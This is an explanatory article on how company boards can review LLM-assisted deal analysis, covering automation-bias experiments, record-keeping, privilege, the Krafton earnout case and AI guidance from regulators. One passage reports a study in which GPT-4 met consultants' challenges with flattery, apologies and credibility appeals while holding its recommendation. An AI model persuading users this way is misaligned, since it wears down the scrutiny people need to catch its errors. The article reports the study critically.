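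Algorithm aversion helped management here, because an auditor who discounts the AI's estimate gives more weight to management's. It could have the opposite effect in a boardroom. The LLM produced part of management's case for buying the supplier, so a director who distrusts AI will probably question management harder. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and auditors have since had several years to get used to AI.

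In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, two of the same researchers, Ulla and Commerford (2023), tested whether the type of tool matters. They recruited 100 auditors with an average of seven and a half years' experience. In their invented case, an oil and gas company had written down a patent by $13.2m. The audit firm's valuation system, E-Val, forecast slower growth and implied a further write-down of $10.5m. Some auditors read that E-Val could learn from experience, and others read that its method was fixed. The researchers also varied how uncertain future gas prices looked. The table shows the average further write-down the auditors proposed.

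| Description of E-Val | Gas prices fairly predictable | Gas prices very uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Learns and adapts | $5.74m | $6.59m |
| Fixed method | $6.73m | $4.97m |

When prices were very uncertain, the auditors gave more weight to the tool that could adapt. This makes some sense, since a fixed method may fail when conditions change. But the evidence is modest. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Even then, if the description made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between $6.59m and $4.97m would arise by chance 6% of the time. The researchers call this strong support for their hypothesis, which seems overstated.

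When auditors could not tell which of two numbers was right, they moved, on average, between 47% and 64% of the way from the client's figure to E-Val's in all four groups. Such a compromise is wrong if either figure was correct, even though it looks prudent.

In a second experiment, 145 people with business degrees estimated the patent's value before they saw E-Val's figure. They too relied more on the adaptable version when uncertainty was high. But E-Val's figure was always 20% below the participant's own estimate, so it contained no information about the patent. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether following the tool was wise, only how willing people were to do it.

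### Experienced auditors who feel out of date

Auditors may also discount AI because it makes them doubt their own skills. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, an article for the Illinois CPA Society, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) describe their experiments, in which highly experienced auditors ranked their professional skills. Most put data analytics and IT near the bottom. They then wrote about the importance of either their strongest or their weakest skills.

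They then assessed a discount rate that management had proposed for a valuation. The rate was aggressive, and a human specialist told them so in every version of the case. The versions differed in how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

Auditors who had written about their weakest skills were significantly more likely to discount the advice that relied heavily on AI. They also considered the specialist less competent, although the specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in every version. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not show this effect. In a second experiment, auditors who had reflected on their strengths gave advice that relied on AI more weight than a neutral group did.

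Peecher and colleagues recommend that firms remind experienced staff of what they are good at. This would have improved audits in their experiment, where the advice was always sound. They did not test what the reminder does when the AI is wrong. If it simply makes people more willing to accept AI-supported advice, it could increase automation bias as much as it reduces aversion.

### A boss's preference and an impressive tool

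An experiment on goodwill comes closest to the test the supplier's new owner will face a year after the purchase. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes how 84 auditors assessed management's claim that a business unit was still worth enough to support its goodwill. The researchers had inflated management's valuation by planting errors and inconsistencies in the case.

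The auditors were told that the partner in charge thought previous audits had been either too sceptical or not sceptical enough, and that their analytics tool was either more or less sophisticated than others on the market. When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors who were told the tool was more sophisticated gave too much weight to evidence that suited the partner, but those who were told it was less sophisticated did not. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the description of the tool made no difference.

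The researchers suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of the tool carries over to the judgement the auditor makes with it. The auditors also seem to have expected the partner to approve of a lenient conclusion more readily if they had reached it with a sophisticated tool.

The same combination is likely in the deal team. An analyst knows that the chief executive wants the supplier, and the company has just spent heavily on an AI system that it praises in staff newsletters, so a favourable forecast from that system suits everyone. The experiment suggests that this praise could make the analyst more inclined to please the chief executive, even if nobody has told the analyst what to conclude.

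### Executives who receive an AI valuation

In a 2024 study by Cassandra Estep, Emily Griffith and Nikki MacKenzie, financial executives showed little sign of aversion to AI. Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) gives the study's main figures. Of the 115 participants, 62% were chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers. They decided how far to lower the value of a fictional company's patent, which the auditor thought was worth less than the company did.

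The researchers divided the executives into four groups, varying whether the company and the auditor each used human specialists or an AI system to value the patent. When the company used AI, executives moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure if it came from AI than if it came from a person, a difference of $1,045,391 in the patent's value. When the company used only people, executives rated the auditor's AI valuation almost as reasonable as a human one.

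Goizueta Business School, where Estep teaches, reports that the executives accepted more because they thought the auditor's figure was more accurate. Estep thinks the company's own use of AI signals that AI is an acceptable way to do the work. That is a poor reason to trust a particular valuation, because one company's use of AI has no bearing on whether another firm's system valued a patent correctly.

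The result is partly encouraging because the executives accepted a lower asset value, although executives usually prefer higher ones. An experiment about one patent cannot support the Wisconsin School of Business's broader conclusion that "financial managers trust AI", but it does suggest that a company that uses LLMs every day may become less critical of AI work from its bank or consultants.

Executives may also be more willing to accept AI evidence when it does not surprise them. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations*, client managers offered larger concessions before negotiating when the evidence for an adjustment came from AI rather than a human specialist, as long as the amount was within the range they expected. So the finance chief might accept a growth rate slightly above her own guess more readily from an LLM than from a human specialist.

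### Consultants who argued with GPT-4

Many people check an LLM's answer by questioning the LLM. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* studied 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per consultant, and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. Walsh describes the results for MIT's business school in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

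When consultants asked for justification, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and arguments for its original recommendation. When they pressed further, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the recommendation stayed the same. Replies to later questions used a wider range of tactics, including claims to credibility and appeals to partnership. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

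A finance chief who doubts the 9% growth forecast may well ask the LLM "are you sure?". The reply would probably make her more confident, although it is no better as evidence than the LLM's first explanation. If the LLM immediately agreed with her and offered 6% instead, that change under pressure would not be evidence either.

Downes, a researcher who reviews work on learning and technology, points out that the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4 and that the case may not have had a correct answer. If two brands were reasonable choices, an LLM that defended its choice was doing what a competent colleague might do. Walsh describes GPT-4's tactics in detail but gives no figure for how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation. Newer models may respond differently, and a company can find out how its own LLM behaves by challenging it on questions with known answers.

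### What makes people trust AI too much or too little

Some reviewers are probably more trusting than others, but the same reviewer can also trust too much in one case and too little in another. Auditors show both tendencies with human experts too. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, cite research that auditors often fail to test the data and assumptions behind a specialist's valuation, and other research that they often ignore specialists' work. The circumstances of the review seem to matter at least as much as the reviewer's general attitude to machines.

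The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work or if they had a more favourable view of AI.

Checking the contract list for missed clauses takes a serious amount of work. Suppose the LLM misses 1% of the 120 change-of-control clauses and raises no false alarms. The roughly 781 contracts it did not list will contain 1.2 missed clauses on average, so a lawyer would have to read about 650 contracts to find each one. At half an hour per contract, that is 325 hours. Few people can stay alert through hundreds of correct results, and a reviewer who finds nothing on the first day may understandably skim on the second.

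Too many false alarms also make people careless. In an experiment with practising auditors, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found little professional scepticism in response to red flags when the data tool often raised false ones. A company that sets its LLM to flag every doubtful clause will miss fewer doubtful clauses, but the lawyers may stop taking the flags seriously.

Reviewers seem to catch more errors when they know the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their work. The evidence was much weaker in the studies where experts did show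 the bias on such tasks. Thirteen studies are too few to settle the matter, but a commercial lawyer reviewing contracts will probably do better than the figures from online experiments suggest.

A growth forecast is a less favourable case for human review. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict something, and the survey suggests that the difficulty of prediction worsens the bias. Directors who have never worked in the supplier's industry may resemble the online workers more than the experts.

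Knowing about AI may help reviewers catch errors less than expected. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how participants from West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public used AI advice on identification tasks. When the task was easy and the advice was wrong, the West Point participants followed it significantly less often. Neither beliefs about AI nor a background in AI predicted who would follow it. The larger experiment, with 2,784 people, found that attitudes did have an effect, so the question remains open. Still, a board should not assume that a half-day course on how LLMs work will make its members good reviewers.

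### What the experiments leave open

In these studies of auditors, executives and consultants, only the consultants worked with a real LLM. The others received a chart, a valuation or a description of a system. An LLM writes fluent reports, which may affect a reader differently from a single figure. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people using fluent AI assistance felt they understood a subject well when they had learned least about it. Experiments that used only numbers may therefore understate automation bias among readers of board papers.

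All the business cases were also fictional, so mistakes lost no money and reviewers didn't have to explain them to a regulator. Responsibility for a real decision might make reviewers more careful than the experiments suggest. But a real deal has deadlines, a chief executive who wants it and several hundred pages of other papers, which could make them less careful.

None of these experiments put directors or audit committee members in their normal role. The closest participants were the senior executives in the patent study, but valuing an asset is a different job from questioning a recommendation. The experiments also tested individuals, while a board discusses the paper as a group. In a group, a sceptical director may alert the others, or may stay quiet because the others seem satisfied.

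A director therefore cannot take 26%, or any other figure here, as the share of errors that reviewers catch in AI-assisted analysis. The figures are better evidence of what makes a review better or worse, because each experiment compared groups that did the same task under different conditions.

### Ways of reviewing that have evidence behind them

Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer has the most direct support. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. Researchers call such techniques cognitive forcing, because they make people think when they might otherwise just accept an answer.

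The finance chief could write down a growth rate for the supplier, with her reasons, before opening the LLM's forecast. The company would then also have a record of how much the LLM influenced her. Ulla and Commerford used a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. If the finance chief starts at 5%, sees the LLM's 9% and settles on 6%, the weight is (6 − 5) / (9 − 5), or 0.25. The directors can then ask what she found in the forecast that justified the extra percentage point. If she had looked at the 9% first, she might not know how much it had influenced her.

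With this technique, a finance chief who starts with a bad number may defend it against a better one, because people tend to discount advice once they are attached to their own estimate. The technique also works poorly for the contract list, since she can't form a view on 900 contracts without reading them.

The company should make each entry on the list as easy as possible to check. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact clause lets a lawyer confirm an entry in a minute. A paragraph on why the LLM flagged the clause as important takes longer to read and may only make the entry more convincing. Links don't help anyone check contracts that aren't on the list, so lawyers should spend the hours saved reading those.

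The 54% figure suggests involving reviewers before the analysis is run. A lawyer who helps write the search prompt and choose the test contracts may feel more responsible for following up oddities in the result, but she would no longer be an independent checker. Reviewers who did not help build the analysis should at least receive a memo explaining how it was made, even if the memo has only a small effect.

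Other findings suggest that reviewers should check the 9% against the supplier's accounts and the cited study rather than argue with the LLM. Walsh also reports a suggestion to have other LLMs criticise the first one's output, but those may share its mistakes. The findings also suggest that senior people should avoid announcing the conclusion they want, and that the company should describe its AI system by its test results, without words such as "advanced".

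A company can also measure how well its own reviewers catch errors by planting some, as the experimenters did. Suppose that, before the lawyers review the LLM's list, an internal auditor secretly removes ten contracts that contain the clause. If the lawyers check only the entries on the list, they will find none of the ten, and the company will learn that its review cannot detect omissions.

Suppose instead that the lawyers also search the unlisted contracts, and find seven of the ten removed contracts plus three that the LLM had missed. They caught 70% of the planted omissions. If they caught the same share of the real ones, there were about four (3 / 0.7), and one is probably still missing. Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate, since the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between 35% and 93%. The 70% is also likely to be too high, because the LLM had found the ten removed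 clauses and they may be easier to spot than those it missed. The internal auditor needs to put the ten contracts back before the list goes to the board.

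## Which records of AI use to keep, and who can obtain them

An internal auditor who tests the lawyers by removing ten contracts from the LLM's list has to keep the original list in order to put the ten back. The company may also need that list years later. If the supplier's largest customer leaves and the £200m looks wasted, shareholders, the external auditor and perhaps a regulator will want to know why the board believed that few customers could leave.

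Some people think the company should keep every record behind the analysis, because nobody can test the conclusion without them. Others, mostly lawyers, reply that an opponent may use those records against the company in court.

### What a later reader needs

The board paper for the supplier states that the LLM's growth figure was 9% and that the chief financial officer chose 6%. To test that choice in 2029, a reader needs the prompt and any documents supplied with it, the tool's name and version, the original answer, and the changes people made afterwards. The reader needs the prompt to see whether the analyst mentioned the price, and the version to tell whether the company's test results apply. If only an edited contract list survives, the reader can't tell whether a mistake in it came from the LLM or an analyst. Running the prompt again is a poor substitute for these records because the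 answer may differ and the vendor may have withdrawn the model.

ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, already requires the audit file to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained, and how it reached its significant conclusions and judgements. The team's spoken explanations can clarify the file but can't replace it. That auditor doesn't have to be able to reproduce the work, so the rule is workable for LLMs that give varying answers.

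ISA 230 also lets auditors leave out material such as superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking. But if they find information that conflicts with their final conclusion on a significant matter, they must record how they dealt with it. By the same principle, a company that ran a prompt about growth several times would keep the answers it discarded and its reasons for rejecting them.

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) explains what UK audit firms should document when they use AI tools. It divides the records between a central file for each tool and the file for a particular audit. The central file covers what the tool does, when staff may use it, why the firm is confident that it works, and when the firm approved and retired each version. The audit file covers why the team thought the tool was appropriate, which version it used, how it configured the tool, and what data or prompts it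 entered. A company could divide its own records the same way, for example by keeping the results of a test on 300 old contracts centrally and the prompts about a supplier in the deal file.

When a vendor updates its tool continuously, without version numbers, the FRC expects the firm to document how it makes sure the tool is still suitable. For the contract search, the deal team could record the date of the search and the result of a short test run that day.

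The regulator also warns that over-documentation takes time away from work that would do more for audit quality. It accepts less documentation about a research tool if the team checks all the output against the cited sources. An analyst did this for the supplier's market research, so less documentation would be acceptable there, but not for the contract search, where the main danger is that the tool missed something.

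The FRC's guidance is not prescriptive even for auditors, and it does not apply to boards. Maria Lucia Passador and Maria Lillà Montagnani, professors at Bocconi University in Milan, propose changing the law in the EU to set similar expectations for directors. Their business judgment rule would protect only directors who question algorithmic tools, demand traceability and "document the rationale for relying on machine-generated insights", according to the governance magazine Board Agenda. A board could already record its reasons with little effort. One sentence in the minutes might state that the directors relied on the contract list because two lawyers had checked 60 contracts, and that they knew 840 remained unread.

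### Why lawyers want fewer records

In a lawsuit, each side can usually obtain the other's relevant documents, a process that American lawyers call discovery and English lawyers call disclosure. Many regulators can also demand documents. An Australian article on Mondaq says that a regulator or plaintiff could one day read the questions a director typed into an AI tool about the board papers, as well as transcripts of board meetings.

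The American law firm Goodwin's *Governing the Board’s Own Use of AI* (2026) makes the fullest case for restraint in record-keeping, concluding that "a more detailed record is not a more protective one". A board meeting may now produce a recording, a transcript, several drafts of the minutes and a log of prompts, and anyone who obtains them can search them by keyword. If a transcript survives alongside the approved minutes, an opponent can compare the two and argue that the minutes were sanitised. The transcript may also attribute a remark to the wrong director.

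Goodwin adds that directors may speak less freely if they expect their words to be repeated in court. This is plausible, since a director with a half-formed doubt about the contract list might keep quiet, but the law firms that raise the concern offer no measurements. Boards have in any case been slow to use AI to record meetings. Fasken, citing the May 2026 Nasdaq study, reports that 18% of respondents used AI to take notes at board meetings and 15% used it to transcribe or summarise them.

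The firm recommends deleting records on a fixed schedule, rather than deleting whatever looks awkward, and stopping automatically when a legal hold (an instruction to preserve everything relevant to an expected lawsuit) begins. A company that deletes its chats just after bad news risks being accused of spoliation, the destruction of evidence. Another article on Mondaq likewise describes routine deletion of AI transcripts as potentially defensible until a duty to preserve them arises.

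Deleting a chat from a consumer account may not erase it. Goodwin describes a federal order that made a major AI provider preserve chats its users had deleted, including "temporary" ones. The description matches Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's May 2025 order against OpenAI, in copyright litigation that involves the *New York Times*. That order excluded enterprise customers and customers with zero-data-retention terms, under which the vendor stores neither prompts nor answers. Such terms protect confidentiality, but the vendor then has no copy to give back, so the deal team has to save the evidence itself.

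### When legal privilege protects a conversation with AI

Legal privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer from an opponent. American law separately protects work product, which is material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation. On 10 February 2026, two federal courts ruled on whether these protections cover conversations with an AI tool, and reached opposite results.

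In the New York case *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection kept a criminal defendant's exchanges with an AI platform from the government. Bradley Heppner had used a publicly available tool without direction from his lawyers. The tool was not a lawyer, and its terms disclosed that the provider could share users' data. Morrison Foerster's *Privilege in the Age of AI* warns that sending such exchanges to a lawyer afterwards may not protect them.

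In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan protected the AI queries of a woman who was representing herself. Goodwin attributes the different outcome in Heppner's case to the rule that disclosure to any outsider generally destroys privilege, while only disclosure to an adversary destroys work-product protection. But Heppner lost on work product too, so that can't be the whole explanation. He had lawyers and acted without them, whereas Warner had none and her queries reflected her own thinking about her case.

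According to Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), some commentators overstate *Heppner* when they conclude that using generative AI on a legal matter automatically waives privilege. The paper points out that Judge Rakoff applied principles that do not depend on the technology. Debevoise's *SDNY Rules AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected by Privilege* (2026) says that using enterprise tools would probably strengthen a claim to privilege but would not guarantee it.

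Most AI-assisted analysis in a board paper was never privileged. A growth forecast, for example, is neither legal advice nor preparation for a lawsuit, even if it was produced on an enterprise tool. Privilege matters mainly for the law firm's advice on what the change-of-control clauses mean. Goodwin recommends keeping legal content separate from ordinary business analysis in prompts and outputs, so the deal team should not paste that advice into the chat that produced the market research.

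### What the ChatGPT conversations proved in *Krafton*

Fasken mentions, without naming it, an ongoing Delaware acquisition dispute in which the sellers relied heavily on a senior executive's exchanges with an AI chatbot. The facts match *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), which the court partly decided in March. A second phase, about money, was still to come.

Krafton had promised to leave the leaders of a games studio it bought in operational control and to dismiss them only for cause. In May 2025 its finance team forecast that a new game would trigger a further payment of about $192m to the sellers. Maria Park, a colleague, warned the chief executive, Changhan Kim, that the company would probably still owe the money if it dismissed the leaders for cause. Kim consulted ChatGPT, which also answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel.

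ChatGPT later produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario". Its recommendations included locking down the rights to publish the game and framing the dispute as a matter of quality and fans' trust. Will found that Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month, then dismissed the three leaders.

The conversations were evidence of motive, but whether Krafton had breached the contract depended on its terms. In its dismissal letters, Krafton blamed a plan to release the game too early. In court it argued instead that two of the leaders had hidden their reduced roles and that all three had downloaded company data. Will rejected the first argument because messages and salary records showed that Krafton knew about the roles. She rejected the second because the leaders had been trying to protect the data, and the downloads were grounds for dismissal under the contract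 only if they were intentionally dishonest.

The ChatGPT strategy also helped her decide whether Krafton would really have dismissed the leaders over the downloads. She did not believe the executives who said it would have, because their messages and the strategy showed they were looking for a way to avoid the payment.

Krafton would therefore probably have lost without the ChatGPT evidence. The title of Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger's *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* gives the conversations too much weight, because the messages between Kim and Park were at least as damaging. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* draws the safer lesson that executives' prompts may not be privileged and may become evidence.

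Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the payment. The court still saw ChatGPT's answer and the strategy, because he had reported the answer to Park in a Slack message and shared the strategy with another executive. Will noted the deletion in a footnote and did not rely on it in finding a breach, but another judge might presume that a missing log was unfavourable to the person who deleted it.

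### What shareholders can inspect in Delaware

The sellers obtained Kim's messages after they had sued, but shareholders in a Delaware company can ask for some records before suing. Section 220 of the state's General Corporation Law lets them inspect books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing they have a credible basis to suspect. Before 2025, courts sometimes ordered companies to produce emails when the formal records were inadequate.

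In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right by listing what counts as books and records. The list includes minutes of board and committee meetings, materials directors received in connection with a decision, annual accounts for the last three years, and questionnaires about directors' independence. Shareholders must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. To get other records, they generally have to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are necessary and essential.

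If the company acquiring the supplier were incorporated in Delaware, its shareholders could ask for the board paper, including the statement on AI. They normally could not get a director's private questions to ChatGPT, or the LLM's original output from the deal file unless management had attached it to the paper. Both could still be disclosed in discovery after a lawsuit began. In the UK, shareholders have no general right to inspect board minutes.

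If a Delaware company keeps no minutes, a court may order it to produce their functional equivalent, as far as the shareholder's purpose requires. A board that let software transcribe its meeting and never approved minutes might therefore have to hand over the transcript, the record Goodwin most wants boards not to keep.

Gaps in the minutes can also hurt directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. He had used section 220 to obtain board records, and the minutes showed no sign that the board regularly discussed food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed, partly for that reason. At that stage the court had to draw reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favour, so its ruling was not a finding of liability. But directors who had discussed food safety at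 length and recorded nothing would have faced the same inference that they had not discussed it. In *ASIC v Bekier*, the business judgment defence also failed because no decision was recorded.

### What to keep for the supplier purchase

The company can address most of these concerns by separating the evidence for the analysis from the discussion around it. The tables assume a UK company, which must keep board minutes for at least ten years. The other periods are suggestions. Seven years covers the six-year limit on most English contract claims, plus a margin. If the company signs the acquisition agreement as a deed, the limit is 12 years, so it should keep the evidence for longer.

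**Evidence for the analysis**

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The 900 contracts as the LLM received them, including the poor scans | 7 years | Nobody can check the list without them |
| Every prompt behind a figure or claim in the paper, with the rest of that conversation | 7 years | It may show pressure towards an answer or a narrow search |
| Tool, version, settings and date, with the test results | 7 years | They show whether the tests apply to this search |
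| The original list and forecast, including discarded runs and any reasoning trace | 7 years | They separate the LLM's errors from later edits |
| Copies of the cited sources | 7 years | Web pages change or disappear |
| Which 60 contracts the lawyers read, and what they found | 7 years | Someone else can repeat the check |
| A note of material edits, such as the change from 9% to 6%, with reasons | 7 years | It shows which judgements people made |
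| The board paper and AI statement as the directors received them | 10 years | They show what the directors knew |
| The approved minutes, with the board's reason for relying on the analysis | 10 years | They prove that the board made a decision, and on what basis |

**Discussion around it**

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Working drafts of the board paper | Until the board approves the minutes | The note of edits covers material changes |
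| The deal team's chats that contributed nothing to the paper | 90 days | They are preliminary thinking |
| Directors' questions to the company's AI tool | 90 days | They are private preparation, and the minutes record what directors asked in the meeting |
| A recording or transcript, if the board allows one | Until the board approves the minutes | Its only use is to check the minutes |
| Legal advice, and AI work that lawyers directed | 7 years, in a separate file | Mixing it with business analysis weakens a claim to privilege |

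A legal hold overrides every deletion date in both tables. If the company's AI tool deletes chats after 90 days, somebody has to copy the evidence into the deal file before then, preferably on the day of the search. Six weeks later, an analyst may not remember which chat produced the 9% figure.

### What the separation leaves unsettled

Dividing the company's records this way resolves much of the disagreement. Nobody needs a transcript of the board's debate to test the 6% growth rate, and Goodwin objects mainly to transcripts, surplus drafts and stray prompts, not to a file of contracts and checks. The condensed minutes Goodwin prefers can still include a sentence giving the rationale that Passador and Montagnani want.

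However, a prompt can belong in both tables. The analyst's sentence about the growth needed to justify the price may help to explain the LLM's 9%, but it is also the sentence an opposing lawyer would most like to find. It stays in the first table because a company that removes embarrassing prompts from its evidence can no longer show how it reached the forecast. Some litigators would disagree, but they could tell staff to leave the required growth out of the prompt, which would improve both the forecast and the record.

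An executive at Star Entertainment removed information from a draft paper before it went to the directors. An executive who wants to hide a change will not record it in a note of material edits. Keeping the first complete draft for seven years would preserve evidence of the change, but it would also give an opponent another document to compare with the final version.

The evidence can also count against the directors. If a customer whose contract is among the 840 unread ones leaves, the file will prove that the board knew nobody had read them. Deleting the file would make matters worse. The directors can protect themselves by having lawyers read more of the contracts before the vote, or by recording why they thought the risk acceptable.

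## How much evidence to ask for, and for which decisions

The directors could have lawyers read all 840 remaining contracts before they vote on the supplier. They could also ask management to test the LLM on thousands of old contracts, run the growth prompt 20 times and get a second firm's opinion on the market research. But if they asked for this much on every proposal, management would spend more time documenting analysis than doing it, so they need a way to decide which evidence is worth the effort.

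### What makes a demand reasonable

The size of the decision matters because it limits how much an error can cost. The possible loss is the useful figure, and it is usually smaller than the sum the board is approving. If the company pays £200m for a supplier that turns out to be worth £178m, it has lost £22m.

A decision that the company can reverse needs less evidence in advance. If an LLM's analysis suggests raising prices in one region, the company can try the new prices for a month and then change them back. It can't undo the purchase of a supplier, but it can limit some of the consequences. The contract could let the company withdraw unless the supplier's ten largest customers agree to stay under the new owner. The seller could also warrant that the list of change-of-control clauses is complete, although if it isn't, the company could only claim damages, usually up to a cap and before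 a deadline.

Directors should also find out how much the conclusion depends on the AI-assisted part. They can ask management to change the LLM's figure and see whether the recommendation changes. In the model disclosure statement, the company would be paying too much if growth fell below 4%, so a modest error in the growth rate could turn a good purchase into a bad one. An error in the size of the supplier's market might not affect the recommendation if nobody used that figure in the valuation.

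Errors differ in how soon people notice them. A wrong figure for last year's sales will soon conflict with the accounts, whereas a missing contract may go unnoticed until the customer leaves. People also build on early mistakes. *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (A&O Shearman, 2026) warns that, in cyber-attacks, unchecked errors in AI output can enter risk assessments and shape a company's account of events long after the facts have changed. A deal team under a deadline could easily build on a wrong market figure that an LLM supplied in the first week.

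The last factor is what the check costs in money and time. Directors can set that cost against the loss the check might prevent.

### How many more contracts to read

Suppose the 100 most valuable unread contracts bring in 30% of the supplier's revenue and the other 740 bring in 10%. The lawyers found one missed clause in their random 50, so assume the LLM missed a clause in 2% of the unread contracts. Assume also that one in four customers with such a clause would leave. The expected loss from missed clauses is then

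miss rate × share of revenue × chance of leaving × price

For the 100 most valuable contracts, this gives 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.25 × £200m, or £300,000. The table compares the two groups, assuming a cost of £150 per contract and five lawyers reading.

| Unread contracts | Expected loss from missed clauses | Cost of reading them | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most valuable | £300,000 | £15,000 | 1.5 |
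| Other 740 | £100,000 | £111,000 | 11 |

Reading the first group is clearly worthwhile, and reading the second roughly breaks even. The estimate is rough. It assumes the supplier's value would fall in proportion to its revenue, which probably understates the loss because many of the supplier's costs would stay the same. It also assumes, optimistically, that finding a clause in time would let the company avoid the whole loss. The 2% figure is based on a single missed clause.

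Because that rate is so uncertain, the lawyers should read in stages. If they find five missed clauses in the first 100 contracts, 5% becomes a better guess, the expected loss in the other 740 rises to £250,000, and reading those is also worth the cost. If they find none, the board can reasonably stop the review.

The lawyers' fees don't include the cost of delay. Suppose the purchase is worth £10m more to the company than it costs, and an eleven-day wait adds five percentage points to the chance that a rival buys the supplier. The expected cost of waiting is then £500,000, more than four times the fees. A delay of a day and a half would be much easier to fit into the schedule.

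### What the law requires and what supervisors expect

No UK statute specifies how much checking an AI-assisted board paper needs. Directors have a duty of care, and section 173 of the Companies Act also requires each of them to exercise independent judgment. Mondaq's *Deploying AI To Assist Board Decision-Making* (2026) sets out what English courts consider when a director has relied on an adviser. They consider whether the adviser was fit for the purpose, and whether the director had any reason to doubt the advice, asked all reasonable questions, and could have been expected to form a view personally. The article applies these tests to AI by analogy and cites no English case on AI. The tests still suit the supplier purchase well, because a director who has read that the LLM missed a clause in the random sample has a reason to doubt the list.

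Financial supervisors have been more specific about AI, but most of their statements are guidance.

| Source | Whom it covers | Status | What it asks of boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies Act 2006, sections 173 and 174 | Directors of UK companies | Binding law | Independent judgment and reasonable care, with no mention of AI |
| UK Corporate Governance Code, Provision 29 | Commercial companies and closed-ended funds with a main London listing | Comply or explain | A yearly declaration on material controls |
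| PRA statement SS1/23 | UK banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use their own capital models | Supervisory expectation | Approval and oversight of the framework for model risk |
| APRA letter, April 2026 | Australian banks, insurers and superannuation trustees | Guidance | Enough understanding of AI to challenge management, and oversight of AI strategy |
| Singapore's AI guidelines, October 2026 | All financial institutions in Singapore | Guidelines, in phases from October 2027 | Effective oversight of AI risks, with clear accountabilities |

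The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined a group of large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees in late 2025. In its letter of 30 April, APRA (2026) reported that many boards were still developing the technical knowledge to challenge management on AI, and that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries. It expects boards, at a minimum, to know enough to set direction and challenge management, and to oversee an AI strategy that fits the company's risk appetite. The strategy should include triggers for action when a system does not work as expected.

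APRA calls the letter guidance and said at the time that it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". It also threatened enforcement against entities that fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size, scale and complexity. It can take enforcement action without new requirements because the prudential standards that already apply to these entities are binding. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin adds that legislation, the Financial Accountability Regime, obliges named executives and directors to take reasonable steps to prevent matters that could harm the institution's prudential standing.

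APRA considers checks on samples at one point in time ill suited to AI systems that change and degrade. That is right for a system that assesses loans every day, but the criticism needs care before a board applies it to a single deal. The search of the supplier's contracts happened once, so a sample of its results does not go out of date.

Singapore's central bank has published the most detailed scheme for deciding how much control is enough. In its draft, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) asked institutions to judge each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, replied that oversight should depend on context, use and impact, and that new duties should not duplicate the authority's existing rules on technology risk. ASIFMA's members would bear the cost of any duplication. The final guidelines,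 published on 7 October 2026, let institutions use their existing governance structures if these provide adequate oversight, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that basic policies are enough where poor AI performance is unlikely to cause material harm, such as proofreading emails or summarising internal meeting notes. Lending and insurance decisions need stricter controls. A board could borrow this approach if it sorts uses by the decision they inform. An LLM that summarises meeting notes does similar work to one that summarises 900 contracts, but only the second could lead the company to overpay for a supplier.

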